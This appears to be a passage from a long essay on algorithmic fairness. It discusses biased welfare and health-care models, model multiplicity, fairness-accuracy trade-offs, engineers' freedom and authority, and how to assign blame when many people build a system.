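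De Zwart suggested that the city should instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The Dutch benefits service has used a model with a similarly helpful purpose since 2022. It finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit so that the service can offer them a personal adviser, and by June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help. But in May 2025 the national audit office warned that the advisers' colleagues who look for abuse could read the notes of conversations with parents. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the service was still using the model in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register. A more accurate model would not protect a parent who tells an adviser about an unreported change in salary, because that depends on who is allowed to open the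 notes.

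## How much do engineers' own choices change the outcome?

Amsterdam's engineers could reweight their records, but their only evidence of who had filled in a form wrongly was the investigators' own verdicts. Other engineers have had access to a better measure, and their use of it is the best evidence against the strong claim that only changes to the system or to society can make decisions fair.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

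Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial models to pick candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

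The model did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so its cost predictions roughly met calibration, the one criterion that Hedden's coin example did not rule out. But at the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, and lower trust in doctors.

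The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, using the same method and changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated most at risk.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
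| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

If the top group had 1,000 places, the switch from predicting cost to predicting illness would raise the number of Black patients in it from 141 to 267. The new group accounts for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost the same share of the emergencies and hospital stays that the programme exists to prevent. (The paper also gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. It relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no model can know in advance.)

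Unlike Kentucky's judges, the doctors in this hospital did little to change the model's effects. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted illness had been picked. The choice of label mattered far more here than the human check that followed it.

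Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the model's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested a new label that combined health and cost. With no other changes, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company planned to include the improvements in a later version, but this test on records doesn't show how many patients eventually got a nurse.

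### Asking patients where it hurts

The label can also come from a different person. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophy paper, singles out a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues because they built their model to remedy a health disparity. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than others, and the usual X-ray grades explain little of the difference. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. The grades may also miss something, since doctors developed them decades ago by studying white British patients.

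The researchers trained a model to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They used 2,877 patients for training and tested the model on 1,295 others. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on a 100-point pain scale. The gap was 9.7 points among knees with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among knees with the same model score. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the model for 43%, so a good deal of the pain that the grade left unexplained was visible in the X-rays.

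The choice of training patients also mattered. On average, models trained on a racially mixed group explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did. A model trained on the same number of patients, none of them Black, explained only 2.3 times as much as the standard grade.

If surgeons used the model's score instead of the standard grade to define severe arthritis, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would double from 11% to 22%. This estimate is more speculative than the hospital result because the researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions. They also could not tell which features of the X-ray the model relied on, and even the model's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients.

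Both studies worked because researchers could measure what mattered without relying on the process that had caused the bias. Hospital records included diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills, and patients could describe their own pain. A welfare office has no equivalent of a blood test. The closest substitute would be random checks like those Amsterdam later planned, which the engineers would need the office to pay for.

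### Many models, one accuracy

Engineers can still have a choice when the label and the data are fixed. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a fairer model need not be less accurate, because almost any prediction problem has many equally accurate models that make different mistakes about different people. This is known as model multiplicity. Two training runs that differ only in a random starting value can produce two such models.

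Suppose an employer wants to interview the qualified people among 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Group A has 60 qualified applicants and group B has 40.

| | Screen 1 | Screen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A interviewed | 64 (52 qualified) | 56 (47 qualified) |
| Group B interviewed | 36 (28 qualified) | 44 (33 qualified) |
| Qualified people interviewed | 80 | 80 |
| Unqualified people interviewed | 20 | 20 |
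| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

The employer has no business reason to prefer either screen, but the gap between the groups' interview rates is 28 points under the first and 12 under the second. Black and colleagues call the second a less discriminatory algorithm. They argue that one almost always exists when a model affects groups unequally, and that developers are unlikely to stumble on it unless they look. Each decision in building a model closes off other possible models, and a team that checks only accuracy never learns what the others would have done. Developers are also better placed to look than rejected applicants, who rarely have the data or the computing power. (Whether American law obliges firms to look is a separate matter.)

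Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out how far this can go in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They score a model by its utility, U = TPR − λ × FPR. TPR is the share of qualified people the model selects, FPR is the share of unqualified people it selects, and λ sets how much false positives count against it. With λ = 1, both screens in the table have a utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

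A perfect screen would have a utility of 1, but it would interview 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to turn away 20 qualified people from group A or interview 20 unqualified people from group B, and either would reduce utility to 0.8. Laufer and colleagues prove the general rule. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the threshold is

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

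where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. Any model with a utility of U* or less has a rival that is at least as useful and selects both groups equally often. Only models above the threshold face an unavoidable trade-off, and real ones seldom get near it.

The proof undercuts a firm that says mathematics forced it to accept a gap. It doesn't show that the firm could build the rival, because the proof allows decision rules that already know who is qualified, and a program that reads CVs does not. Laufer and colleagues identify two more limits:

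- Finding the very least discriminatory model is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case as the number of people grows. But there is a fast way to get as close as one likes, at least if the firm has full information about the population. A firm that is asked only for a significant improvement cannot plead that the search is too hard.
- Results on past data can't settle which model is fairer. Someone could write a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and perfectly equal on another, simply by treating each known person as required. It would be useless for the next applicant. A court therefore has to judge whether a proposed alternative can reasonably be expected to perform as well on new people.

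The second limit also affects regulators, who have only finite data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test starts by assuming there is none, so a regulator with few records may miss one that exists.

Laufer and colleagues also tried the simplest search. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, they retrained models on random resamples of the data or with different random starting values. From up to 100 candidates, they kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, then tested it on a fresh set. The changes are relative to the average candidate.

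| Type of model | How they varied it | Gap in selection rates | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Resampling | 4.5 points smaller | 0.011 lower (could be chance) |
| Logistic regression | Resampling | 1.7 points smaller | 0.019 lower |
| Random forest | New starting value | 0.6 points smaller | 0.013 higher |
| Random forest | Resampling | 1.0 point smaller | 0.012 higher |

The random forest became both fairer and more useful, while the logistic regression became fairer but less useful. The gains were real but small, far smaller than the effect of changing the label in the hospital. On a second dataset, about credit, the gap was tiny to begin with and there were few records, and the search achieved no improvement distinguishable from chance. Choosing a model also involved luck, since the random forest that looked fairest was the fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time.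 An honest team will often discard a model that would have turned out better, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for that.

### What does fairness cost?

If equal treatment usually made a model much worse, engineers would have little room to act. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four programmes that could help only a limited number of cases:

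- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, needed to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first for serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The researchers imagined a scheme to help 1,000 teachers whose requests on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose might go unfunded. They chose it because its data are public.

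The main harm here was missing someone in need, so the researchers compared recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Before any adjustment, recall differed widely between groups in every setting. In Kansas it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador it was as much as 250% higher for one group than for another. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to make recall equal while keeping the total number of places the same. When they tested the cut-offs on later data, the gaps shrank substantially and precision never changed by more than one percentage point.

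When places are scarce, swapping people near the cut-off barely lowers precision, because those on either side of it are nearly equally likely to need help. Suppose the Kansas programme moves 40 of its 500 places from white people just above the cut-off to others just below it. If 50% of the first group would have returned to jail and 48% of the second, the programme reaches an average of 19.2 people in need with those places instead of 20, and its precision falls by 0.16 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme has more places, because it then reaches further down the list, and where the data predict much less well for one group than for another.

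Later work is less encouraging. The table shows that Laufer and colleagues' logistic regression lost some utility. In health care, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to reduce bias by modifying models or thresholds have had varying success and have involved trade-offs. Smola and Smola's theorem implies that some loss is inevitable when base rates differ and a model has to meet criteria from different families. These findings are compatible with those of Rodolfa and colleagues, who asked for one kind of equality, for a fixed number of places, where the trade-off is smallest. That situation is common in public services. They didn't show that the trade-off is small in general, and a lender that has to approve most applicants should not rely on their numbers.

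Their study also casts doubt on the hope that a fairer model is usually available. In Kansas, they trained a wide range of models, and every one had a significant gap, so choosing the least unequal would not have been enough. The separate cut-offs were enough, but they require the programme to know each person's race and act on it, which American law on disparate treatment may forbid in lending or hiring.

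### Does it matter who the engineers are?

People who blame engineers for unfair models sometimes mean that the engineers are prejudiced, or at least too alike to notice a problem. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this on about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were in a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose test scores the researchers knew. To check for discrimination, the researchers also had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

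They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

1. Representative training data.
2. Data with a realistic flaw in who was included. In their plan for the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe it as a convenient sample of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths, and so skewed against women.
3. The flawed data and a plain reminder that bias was possible.
4. The flawed data, the reminder and a short jargon-free guide to correcting for such a sample.

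Incentives were also randomized within each group. The students were assigned a higher or lower pass mark and offered more or less extra credit.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Engineers with good data also spent more hours on the task and responded more to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (random scatter in the errors) rather than systematic error against a group. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and overall the engineers given the guide wrote worse programs than those given only the reminder.

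Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

The experiment partly supports the systemic view. Replacing the engineers, or giving them a warning, did much less than replacing the data, and these engineers had no say in the data they received. But the improvement didn't require any change in society. Women's opportunities to learn mathematics were the same in all four groups, and only the sample differed. Someone chose that sample, and in a company that person may well be another engineer. The finding about the guide is harder to interpret. The researchers assigned the guide at random but not who understood it, so the engineers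 who did may have been more capable to start with. Still, their results show that the flawed data did not make a biased program inevitable.

### Could an engineer have done it alone?

A defender of the systemic view can accept all these results and still argue that the successes were not really the engineers' doing. The hospital model's fault became known only because outsiders had access to its scores, its inputs and the patients' later health. Rodolfa and colleagues worked with governments that supplied the data and helped to decide which disparities mattered. Pierson and colleagues needed X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain, which a publicly funded study had collected for years. Hospitals routinely keep the radiologist's reading of an X-ray, but they pair the image with the patient's own report much less often.

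The reply is right about the knees. No engineer could have produced that model from ordinary hospital files, however good her intentions.

Engineers depend least on other people when they search among equally accurate models. An engineer who has records of applicants' groups and some spare computing time can train 100 versions and keep the one whose results are least unequal across groups. Nobody else has to change anything, and if accuracy holds up, a manager has no loss of performance to object to. The search may narrow the gap between groups by a percentage point or two, or not at all.

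Setting a separate cut-off for each group is only partly an engineer's decision. A careful engineer could write the code in a day. But Rodolfa and colleagues had to settle with each partner how to define the groups and which error did most harm, and an engineer has no special right to make those choices for a county. The researchers add that fairness also depends on how officials act on the predictions.

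The maker of the hospital model could repeat the researchers' analysis on its own data as soon as somebody asked, so one of its engineers could have compared patients' sickness with their scores, by race, years earlier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the failure to several groups. It suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost, compliance staff may not have known how to audit for disparities, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. Any of the three could have raised the alarm. The failure was systemic in the sense that several safeguards failed together, but each safeguard was, or could have been, somebody's job.

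One engineer could therefore have discovered the fault, but she could not have replaced the label alone, because the whole industry predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. On that measure the fairer model looks worse, since the patients it ranks highest account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. An engineer who wanted to sell it would have had to persuade her company to offer hospitals a product that scored lower on the industry's own test.

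## Do engineers have the freedom and the authority to make these choices?

If an engineer had wanted to sell hospitals the fairer model, her company might not have let her build it. Even if it had, a patient could have asked what entitled her to decide who gets a nurse first. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, asks which goals engineers are "equipped and entitled" to take on, and these are two separate questions. Kilbertus also holds that only a systemic approach can make decisions fair, but that this approach has to cover the design decisions of individual engineers.

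### What product teams can change

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues report the first systematic study of how commercial teams deal with fairness. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners, including product managers and designers as well as engineers. They sought out teams whose products had drawn bad press, so the interviewees may care about fairness more than most people in the industry. Many other contacts refused to talk, some because they feared their company's name would leak.

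These teams could change a good deal besides the model. Of the survey respondents, 65% said that their teams had some control over data collection, and most interviewees saw the data as the best place to step in. Only 21% said that their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product. Among those, 73% had collected more data. The survey also found that 40% had tried a "fail-soft" strategy, which means changing the product so that the model's mistakes do less harm. (That 40% is probably a share of the teams that had tried a fix, or about 22 people, since it can't be a share of all the respondents if only 21% had tried anything.)

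One team's image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". The model was no better at telling doctors from nurses, and its captions became slightly less informative, but the team had removed the insult without society having to change first.

People who have the power to change a product may not have the time to do it. When the researchers asked respondents how much their teams prioritised fairness, 36% answered "not at all" and 21% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". Most interviewees said that their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time. They also had to win over colleagues. A manager on a translation product said it would be much easier to get a problem accepted and solved if they had a hundred examples of it, but no time had been set aside to collect them.

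Many teams also lacked the records they needed. An engineer can search among equally accurate models for the least unequal one only if she knows which group each person belongs to. Companies that sell software to American schools are typically not allowed to collect this information about pupils. One team in automated hiring wrote a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, so they could check their main model for bias, but the program was buggy and they decided not to use it. Even the choice an engineer can make most independently may therefore depend on a school district's privacy policy.

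### Answering for one component

The survey measured what teams could do, and a single member can do less. Many engineers don't work on a whole product. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Guidelines on responsible AI often ask engineers to consider how their systems might do harm, but engineers build these systems out of existing software modules that many people work on. The interviewees often thought the guidelines' questions were outside their agency, capability or responsibility.

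Suppose Marta's city buys a component that reads payslips from photographs. Its maker tested it on monthly payslips, and it misreads the weekly ones that cleaning agencies issue. The welfare model then treats the misread income as a sign of an error on the form. The engineer who wrote the component has never heard of Marta's city. The engineer who built the welfare model receives a table of incomes and never sees the photographs. Both can truthfully say that their part met its specification.

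The interviewees' three reasons are not equally good excuses. The engineer without access to the photographs lacks agency, and only somebody else can give it to her. An engineer who doesn't know how to test for differences between groups lacks a capability that she could acquire. One who says that the harm is not her responsibility has made a moral judgement, and she may be wrong. *Dislocated accountabilities* also explains why the judgement comes so easily: as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises it, people answer only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds a practical difficulty. Companies in these chains rarely keep good records, so even an engineer who noticed the misread payslips might struggle to find out who could fix them. (The trouble this causes for anyone who wants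 to assign blame is called the problem of many hands.)

Other practitioners accept more responsibility, within limits. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, government and universities. The interviewees accepted some ethical responsibility and assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, the people who used the product, and the systems themselves, which developed in ways their makers did not control. They deferred to clients and rules on what was right, but they turned broad instructions into a working product, and much of the freedom lies in that step. For example, if a welfare director asks for a system to "stop wrong payments", somebody else still has to decide what the model will predict.

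Samuel, Chubb and Derrick found a similar boundary in 18 interviews with researchers in Britain and Canada who use AI to study population health. The interviewees separated their ethical responsibility for the research from its impact on society.

Fairness may also be a low priority for engineers. Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, most of them team or group leaders. The interviewers showed them eight ethical principles and asked about the ones that mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. However, CSIRO's work includes agriculture and the environment, where a model may not classify people.

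What engineers read may narrow their view further. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 review articles from software engineering with 25 articles from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the software. The other 25 articles emphasised history, structural inequality and power. The comparison probably overstates the contrast, because the researchers looked for humanities articles that criticised engineers' approaches. But if engineers' own literature presents fairness as a property of the software, they will naturally look for it there.

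### What engineers do when someone watches

All the studies of practitioners so far rely on what people told a researcher. Interviewees have a reason to understate their power, since nobody can blame them for not doing what they could not do, and a reason to exaggerate their concern. There is less evidence of what engineers actually do.

*Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) cites research that followed data science projects as they developed and found that explicit thought about values rarely played a part at the start. It also cites a small experiment in which showing software engineers the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour. In the trial by Cowgill and colleagues, which also measured what engineers produced, a reminder about bias had far less effect than good data. Experiments lack the managers and deadlines of a real job, but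 if appeals to conscience achieve little without those pressures, they are unlikely to achieve more under them.

Engineers have occasionally shown more power than the interviews suggest. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter to their chief executive against the company's work with the Pentagon on AI for drones, and Google halted the project. Orr and Davis call the case an anomaly, because companies rarely respond so readily and ethical decisions are rarely so clear. The employees also had press coverage and the support of thousands of colleagues, which a single engineer objecting to the label in a hospital model would not have had.

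Engineers have some freedom to make these choices, but how much varies a great deal. A team that controls its data and its product can do a lot, while an engineer who maintains one component can often do little except report what she sees. An engineer who could make a decision fairer still has to ask whether she has the authority to make it.

### How much of the past should a company correct?

In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose the neighbourhoods where it would offer free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on efficiency and cost. According to an investigation, the service reached Black residents less than half as often as white ones. Narayanan supposes that segregated housing and differences in income and shopping habits affected the result.

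Narayanan thinks it was unjust for Amazon to choose neighbourhoods purely by cost, because this perpetuated existing inequalities, but finds it much less clear what Amazon should have done instead. An invented city with 100,000 white and 50,000 Black residents shows the difficulty. The neighbourhoods the company could add are all Black, and it would lose money by adding them.

| Delivery map | White residents covered | Black residents covered | Extra cost per year |
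|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 80% | 40% | None |
| 10,000 more residents | 80% | 60% | $1 million |
| 20,000 more residents | 80% | 80% | $3 million |

An engineer can calculate every row and write a fairness criterion to fit any of them, by allowing a gap of 40 points, 20 points or none. The company could equalise coverage at no cost by withdrawing the service from half the white residents who have it, but that would help nobody. The data don't show how much of a century of housing discrimination a delivery company should make up for, or whether its customers should pay for this through higher prices.

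Narayanan concludes that scholars cannot settle such questions with a better definition of fairness, and that the questions belong to democratic politics, which for him includes public debate as well as elections. He also argues on practical grounds that a criterion the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophy behind it, and notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States.

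The practical argument is weaker than the argument about authority. A measure can be unpopular and still be owed to someone. Laws against discrimination exist partly to protect minorities from what a majority would tolerate, and people who have already waited for generations may not want to wait for opinion to change. Narayanan has heard that reply from others in the field and thinks it strategically unwise, whatever its moral merits. The argument about authority doesn't depend on public opinion, because it holds that even an engineer with the right answer has no standing to impose it.

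Kilbertus makes the same point by comparing engineers with policy makers. Democracies have mechanisms to stop individual policy makers from writing their private opinions into law, but no such mechanisms exist for machine learning engineers, software developers or the people who collect data. People in these professions are also very unrepresentative of the public. Their unrepresentativeness is a problem of legitimacy more than skill. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, but people may still object when a narrow group decides for everybody.

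The comparison is slightly overstated, because caseworkers aren't elected either. Their authority comes from a chain of instructions that leads back to a parliament, and an engineer at a welfare office can belong to the same chain. This accountability eventually worked in Amsterdam, where an alderman who answered to the city council stopped the pilot. In a private company, engineers ultimately answer to the owners, and the public has a say only through the law.

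Kilbertus's worry is most serious when a choice of values looks like a technical step, because then even in a working chain of command, superiors don't see that there is a choice to review. Narayanan gives the example of allocating donated organs. Doctors and the public might want to save as many lives as possible, but they might also think that some patients deserve an organ more than others. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms favoured saving the most lives over other considerations, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

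### "I'm just an engineer"

Green's essay argues against taking all this as permission for engineers to ignore fairness. It responds to three things data scientists often say when challenged to take a political position, the first of which is "I'm just an engineer."

Green gives the example of the traffic engineers whom American cities called in during the 1920s to deal with the chaos cars were causing. Cities regarded them as disinterested experts. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everybody and retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely, which helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. No legislature had decided that pedestrians should lose the streets, but any other timing would also have favoured somebody. Green argues that an engineer who tries to stay neutral in such a position sides with existing arrangements. In the delivery example,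 an engineer who ships the cheapest map has chosen a row of the table, as has one who ships the most expensive.

This is a good reply to someone who claims to have no influence, but it doesn't give engineers the right to pick whichever row they like. Green doesn't think it does, and warns that leaving core decisions to unelected experts endangers democracy. In Green's view, data scientists should answer for their work but shouldn't have to solve social problems alone.

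Keeping an existing rule can also have more authority behind it than changing it. If a legislature has debated a benefits rule and kept it, an engineer who builds a model to that rule has the legislature's authority, while one who quietly adjusts the model to make up for past injustice has only her own. Green would answer, correctly, that the rule itself may be unjust, but a citizen who thinks so has ways to fight it other than secretly changing a model.

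The argument from authority is much weaker for defaults that nobody chose. The two hiring screens were equally accurate but left different gaps between the groups' interview rates. An engineer who keeps the one with the larger gap because her program produced it first has no mandate for it. Similarly, the developers who trained a hospital model on cost had no mandate from patients to rank them by their bills. In such cases, leaving the default alone is no more democratic than changing it, and the engineer's first duty is to tell someone that there is a choice.

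An engineer can report how a model affects different groups without deciding what justice requires. If she works on the hospital model, she can tell her manager that, at the referral threshold, Black patients are sicker than white patients. She can also record which versions she tried, what each did to each group and who picked the final one, so that a hospital or a court can later see that somebody made a choice. Her manager may not act on her warning, but putting it in writing makes it harder for the manager to claim later that nobody knew.

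Refusing to build something goes further, but it needs no special authority either, because the engineer decides only about her own work. Google's employees withheld only their own company's labour, and the Pentagon could still look for another contractor, which weakens the complaint that they frustrated an elected government's policy. Because the work can go to someone else, one person's refusal often achieves little. Resignation also removes from the team the person most likely to notice the next fault. An engineer with rent to pay may reasonably stay and keep warning, though she has a weaker case for staying and saying nothing.

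### Asking the people affected

If engineers lack the authority to make these choices, perhaps the people affected can give it to them. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* argues that a system can be fair only if its builders justify their measure of fairness for the particular setting and give affected people a way to agree or object. This requirement matters more for predicting who will reoffend, which many people dispute a program should do at all, than for finding tumours, where nearly everyone agrees on what the program should do.

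Expert approval is no substitute for the approval of the people affected. Researchers had published peer-reviewed work that predicted people's mental health from social media, and it seemed acceptable. But many users were outraged when it emerged that Facebook was classifying teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless".

Holstein and colleagues met engineers who wanted this sort of guidance. One technical director said that models assume the future will resemble the past, and asked, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?" But consulting people can produce answers that fairness advocates don't like. A search company tested ways to change its image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men. In user studies, many people objected that the company was manipulating the results, which they saw as a reflection of society.

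A recent attempt at shared design took place at Kiva, an American non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The site recommends loans to lenders, so its design affects which borrowers get money. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops the researchers ran with nine Kiva employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another asked "How much do we want to play God" and preferred to give lenders good filters and let them choose.

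Each workshop chose three indicators of fairness. The most popular were the share of lenders who lend again and the funding rates of loans close to their deadline or target. None of the groups could combine its indicators into an overall judgement, because nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. The researchers plan to use the results in a dashboard to help Kiva's staff discuss fairness, but the workshops did not oblige Kiva to change its recommendations.

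No borrowers or lenders took part. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and reaching borrowers in 79 countries raised problems of language, logistics and ethics. Instead, employees spoke for the groups they worked with. That probably affected the outcome. Employees argued that returning lenders are good for borrowers, because more loans get funded, and as a claim about borrowers in general this may be right. But one employee also guessed that lenders prefer a clear picture of a smiling face. A borrower with a bad camera might have asked for an indicator of how much the photograph matters. (The researchers do propose tracking this, but the groups preferred other measures.)

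Some projects involve users in developing fairness measures. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues describe focus groups in which social media creators and users of a dating app helped to do this. Such groups can show engineers what to measure, but a platform can still ignore the result. Amsterdam, similarly, continued with Smart Check after its council of welfare recipients advised it to stop.

A panel of citizens chosen at random, like a jury, would have a better claim to speak for the public than nine employees have, but its makeup would still matter. Most people on a random panel about welfare checks would never have claimed welfare, and surveys from the Max Planck Society found that such people overestimate how much recipients trust AI with benefit decisions. A panel made up only of recipients would know more about what an investigation is like, but other taxpayers could object that they were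 not represented. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that an open invitation would also be biased, because it tends to attract the people with the most time and the loudest opinions.

A panel also needs a definite question. Few people can say in the abstract how much inequality they would accept, so engineers can work out what each option would do, as in the delivery table, and ask the panel to choose one. The panel also needs a promise from whoever runs the service, who could agree beforehand to follow its choice or give public reasons for rejecting it. Without that promise, the panel gives the engineer useful advice but no more authority than she had before.

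American courts use risk scores to predict, among other things, which defendants will miss a hearing. Kilbertus points out that many do so because they have no childcare or transport, or can't afford to miss a day of work. Better communication and help with childcare and travel would address those causes directly. In 2019 the settlement of a lawsuit in Harris County, Texas, included some of these measures, the firmest commitment in any of these cases. An engineer assigned to predict missed hearings couldn't have promised defendants transport to court, but could have asked why people missed their hearings.

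## Can anyone be blamed when many people built the system?

Suppose the engineer never asks why defendants miss their hearings, and judges go on jailing people who only needed a bus fare. People usually judge whether she deserves blame by the liability model, under which someone who caused a harm is to blame if they had control over their actions and either knew the likely consequences or were at fault for not knowing. This works well when one driver hits one cyclist, but when dozens of people build a system and dozens more use it, it can seem that none of them is to blame.

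### Five people and one rejection

Marta paid her rent on time for six years, then missed two payments one winter when the welfare office paid her nothing for five weeks. She now applies to a city fund that clears arrears for tenants who are likely to keep their homes. A vendor's model estimates each applicant's chance of still living in the same flat a year later. The fund rejects anyone who scores below 0.5, including Marta, who scores 0.41.

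A data labeller at a subcontractor marked thousands of old case files as successes or failures. Her instructions were to count every tenant who left within a year as a failure, even one who had moved to be nearer a new job, as people with irregular hours often do. An engineer trained the model on her labels. He checked a sample against rent records and found that the model rejected 31% of reliable tenants with irregular hours, but only 12% of reliable tenants on a fixed wage. He put this in his test report, which the product manager read. New labels would have taken six weeks and the contract allowed two, so she released the model without telling the city. The vendor's chief executive had tied bonuses to delivery dates, and he sold the product as "tested for fairness" without asking what the tests had found. At the fund, a caseworker could overrule any score, but she had eight minutes for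 each file and had never heard of the gap.

The labeller meets neither condition. She could only follow her instructions or quit, and nobody had told her what the labels were for. The engineer knew about the gap but could not stop the release. He could test and report, and he did both. But he would deserve blame if he later learned what the city had been told about fairness and said nothing.

The case against the product manager is the clearest. She didn't set the deadline and isn't to blame for the bad labels, but she is to blame for not warning the city. Nothing prevented her from doing so, and the city could then have had staff recheck low scores for people with irregular hours.

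The political theorist Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The chief executive can therefore be blamed even though he can truthfully say that he did not know. It is enough that he should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, even if he did not foresee a particular employee's lapse. Someone who pays staff to finish quickly should expect them to neglect test results.

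The caseworker is the hardest to judge. Eight minutes may have been long enough to notice Marta's payment history if it was on the first page of the file, but not if the screen showed only a score.

At least two people therefore deserve some blame, but that conclusion depends heavily on the facts. If the vendor had held no records of working hours, a common obstacle for product teams, the engineer could not have found the gap and the manager would have had nothing to hide. Investigators would then have to ask whether someone should have collected the records.

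### The problem of many hands

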